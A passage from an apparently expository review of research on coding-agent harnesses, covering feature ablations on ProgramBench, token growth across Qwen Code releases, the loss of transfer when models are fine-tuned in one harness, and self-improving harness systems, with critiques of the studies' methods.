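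Where the gain peaks depends on which models a study includes. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites two other studies in which the weakest model gained the most. In one of them, that model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which may already follow instructions well enough to use what the harness offers.

Hu and colleagues' experiment may have exaggerated the value of an elaborate harness because they switched off the models' reasoning. A planning tool or a helper agent may partly replace that reasoning.

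### Which features help with a whole program

To find out where the gains on ProgramBench came from, Hu and colleagues added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and then all together. They call the full version NanoHarness. The table shows the change in score on all 200 tasks. (Since almost no program passes every hidden test, the score must be the average share of tests passed.)

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
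|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Planning with a short task list | small gain | small gain |
| Skills loaded on request | gain | larger gain |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| General subagents | loss | loss |
| Everything (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| *For comparison: OpenCode* | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| *For comparison: Claude Code* | +9.45 | +7.62 |

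A subagent is a separate agent that can take on part of the main agent's work. It starts with an empty record, works in the same folder and returns a report. The general subagents covered the usual stages of a software project: requirements, architecture, code, tests and repair. The task-specific ones studied how the original program behaves, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the submission.

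With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, general subagents increased tool calls by 83% and lowered the score, while task-specific subagents increased tool calls by 73% and raised the score. More activity therefore doesn't explain the difference. But the task-specific subagents also contain the researchers' knowledge of what scores well on ProgramBench. The same advice in the main agent's instructions might have worked as well, but nobody has tested that.

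Two ProgramBench tasks show what better guidance can change. The agent in this benchmark learns what to build by running the original program on inputs of its choice, which is called probing. When Qwen3.7-Max rebuilt jq, a tool for processing JSON data, in mini-SWE-agent, it made 133 probes but missed much of the core functionality, and its program passed 24.7% of the hidden tests. In NanoHarness, it made 43 probes and its program passed 68.2%. When it rebuilt the calendar program calcurse in mini-SWE-agent, it made only 3 probes before it started to write code, and its program passed 61.7%. In NanoHarness, it made 45 probes and its program passed 75.2%.

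The researchers conclude that a good harness makes agents less likely to probe too much or too little. They also show that extreme numbers of probes became rarer across the whole benchmark, which is better evidence than two selected cases. But more sensible probing may be only one of several reasons for the higher scores.

### Why the gains do not add up

With Qwen3.7-Max, the two best features gained 10.5 points when their separate effects are added, but NanoHarness, which contains both, gained only 7.4.

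Some loss is unavoidable because a hidden test counts only once even if either feature alone would make it pass, but this overlap would be small if the features worked independently. Mini-SWE-agent missed 57.1 points, of which the tools recovered 8.0% and the subagents 10.3%. Together, they would then recover 1 − (0.920 × 0.897), or 17.5%, which is 10.0 points. The shortfall must therefore have other causes. The two features may prevent mostly the same failures, the harmful features in NanoHarness may lower its score, or the scores may partly reflect luck.

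A feature can also have a different effect when combined with others. Context compression alone lowered the scores and made Qwen take far fewer steps. But in NanoHarness, which combines compression with other features, Qwen took 28% more steps than in mini-SWE-agent. The other features evidently kept the agent working, so compression may do less harm in NanoHarness than it does alone.

Hu and colleagues tested eight of the 64 possible combinations of six harness features, apparently once each. They did not remove features one at a time from the full harness, which would show whether each is still worth having. A version without compression and general subagents might well score higher. The small gains from planning could be chance. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on bug fixes, too, planning raised the pass rate only for the weakest model.

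### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Commercial harnesses accumulate features quickly, and developers rarely check whether the additions help. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this for Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness, in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, the July study of successive releases that Liu and Han cite. They ran the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, with each of 35 releases, twice on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 3,500 attempts in all.

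The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend across releases (Spearman's ρ = 0.21, *p* = 0.23). One of the earliest releases had the highest rate, 39%. But token use rose from an average of 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest, an increase of about 70% that the researchers describe as nearly double.

Some updates probably helped or harmed performance, but the releases did not improve overall. The two evaluations of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each release's average. If all 35 releases were equally good, the expected gap between the best and the worst would be roughly 10 points, but the actual gap was 16.

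Ben Sghaier and colleagues trace the higher token use to two changes. The first input of an attempt grew by 8%, mainly because of longer instructions and tool descriptions, and attempts took 18% more steps. If the total input grows with the square of the number of steps, these changes multiply it by at most 1.08 × 1.18<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.50, a 50% increase. The rest of the increase may come from longer observations or from a few very long attempts.

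The version 0.1.5 update, for example, rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents their output to the model. The pass rate stayed at 26.0%, but token use rose by 52%. The update passed all the project's automatic tests because they check whether the code works, not how well an agent performs with it.

The study provides little evidence about stronger models or longer tasks. Its ten-minute limit on each attempt may have penalized later releases for taking more steps, and Alibaba may have designed those releases for newer models. But the results give developers a good reason to rerun a benchmark before they ship a new feature.

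### Models trained in one harness

A harness may also suit a model because the model learned to work in it. Developers often fine-tune open models on records of successful attempts. This training makes each recorded action more likely given the input before it, which contains one harness's instructions, tool names and output formats. The model therefore learns the harness's conventions along with how to fix bugs.

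Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured how well such models perform when moved to another harness. The table shows percentage pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the gain over the same model before fine-tuning in parentheses.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
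| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B, before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on records made in OpenHands. Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego scored 44 points lower in OpenCode because its tool calls were in a format that OpenCode could not parse, so most of its attempts contained no usable action.

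Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes these drops, because scores vary less between harnesses before fine-tuning. But a model with a higher score can lose more points. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B lost 21 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. That was 72% of its score, a larger share than any of the three models trained from it lost.

The gains in parentheses are a better guide. Nebius kept only about a quarter of its gain in mini-SWE-agent, which fits the idea that training makes a model dependent on a particular harness. SWE-Lego, however, gained more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, where it was trained. The trained models' developers reported the OpenHands scores themselves, so different test conditions may explain part of the drops.

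The researchers' own training experiment supports the idea more clearly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful attempts in Claude Code. Its pass rate rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, but only by 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Most of the improvement didn't carry over to the other two harnesses, though some did, as the researchers stress.

They suspect that the models mainly learn a harness's way of planning. As evidence, they report that a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the original Qwen3-Coder-30B's score in Claude Code from 42.8% to 57.8%. But Sonnet could explore the code for up to 500 steps before it wrote the plan, so the plan may have contained the diagnosis of the bug. In that case, the gain would come from a stronger model's help rather than from familiar planning habits.

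Much stronger models seem to depend less on a particular harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved about as many of Liu and Han's hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode as in Claude Code, its developer's harness.

### Harnesses that learn from failed attempts

If different models need different harnesses, tuning each harness by hand takes a lot of work. Several systems therefore have a model rewrite the harness based on earlier failures.

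*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, March 2026) uses a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, to search for better harnesses. The agent gets a folder with the code, scores and full records of every harness tried so far. It looks through the records for causes of failure and writes new versions, which the system tests and adds to the folder. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses.

In a text classification experiment, access to the full records helped far more than summaries did. The median harness reached 34.6% accuracy when the agent saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries of the records, and 50.0% when it could read the full records. The summaries apparently left out the details that explain a failure.

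On Terminal-Bench 2, the search started from two good existing harnesses. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 33.7%. But Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so these scores don't show that the gains hold on unseen coding tasks. They checked the code for answers to particular tasks, which rules out hard-coded answers, but the harness could still be overfitted to the benchmark in subtler ways.

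They did test for transfer in other fields. The text classification harness averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, 2.9 points above the best competitor. A harness for olympiad mathematics that looks up similar solved problems raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Four of those models were not used in the search. It is unknown whether a coding harness would transfer as well. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the harness named Meta-Harness did better than GenericAgent but worse than all the others.

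In *Meta-Harness*, a strong model improves a harness that weaker models may use. In June, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had each model improve its own. The system groups failed attempts by cause, and the model proposes small changes to the harness, each aimed at one cause. The system then tests each change on two sets of tasks. The model sees records only from the first set. If Δ<sub>1</sub> and Δ<sub>2</sub> are the changes in the number of tasks solved in the two sets, the system accepts a change when

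Δ<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, Δ<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0, and at least one of them is positive.

Many of the accepted changes concern recovery. The harness for Qwen3.5-35B forbids repeating a failed command unchanged. The one for MiniMax M2.5 interrupts the model after 50 tool messages and prompts it to take the smallest remaining step. GLM-5 had trouble with installed programs that were missing from later shell sessions, so its harness includes instructions for keeping them available.

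All three models improved on both sets in all three benchmarks. On the second set of Terminal-Bench tasks, MiniMax rose from 40.5% to 61.9% and GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%. GLM-5 had the smallest gain on a second set, rising from 48.5% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which is one more success in 66 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues call the second set "held-out", but they use its scores to decide which changes to keep. A change with no real effect would pass the rule by luck at least a quarter of the time, and the rule largely guarantees that neither score falls. Luck can't explain the biggest gains, such as Qwen's rise from 19.5% to 41.5% on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but that gain may have come mostly from fixing a poor starting point. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, what appears to be the same model scored 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified without any special training or tests. Zhang and colleagues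 also don't report how well one model's harness works with another model.

Other systems use different safeguards. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), ModularRSI tests each part of the harness separately, and HarnessCompass checks that changes are general before merging them.

A fairer test scores harnesses on tasks that were not used to revise or select them. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports such a test, run in October on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Models built 27 harnesses and revised each one twice after seeing the results of five games. The average score rose by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on twenty others. The paper also cites a study on Terminal-Bench in which harnesses selected on one set of tasks brought little average gain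 on new ones.

Lin and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They scored each task before the second model could learn from it, so the gains of 2.6 to 19.3 points were on unseen tasks. But many bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from the same projects, and a lesson from one Django bug may help with the next but not with bugs in other projects. The quality of the model that wrote the skills made little difference. On each benchmark, scores with the best and worst skill-writing models differed by at most 3.1 points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

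The instructions in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment allowed models to keep an earlier version of their harness, but none did. When the researchers later picked the version that had scored best on the five practice games, the average gain on the other twenty games rose from 2.8 to 4.5 points, and its interval no longer included zero.
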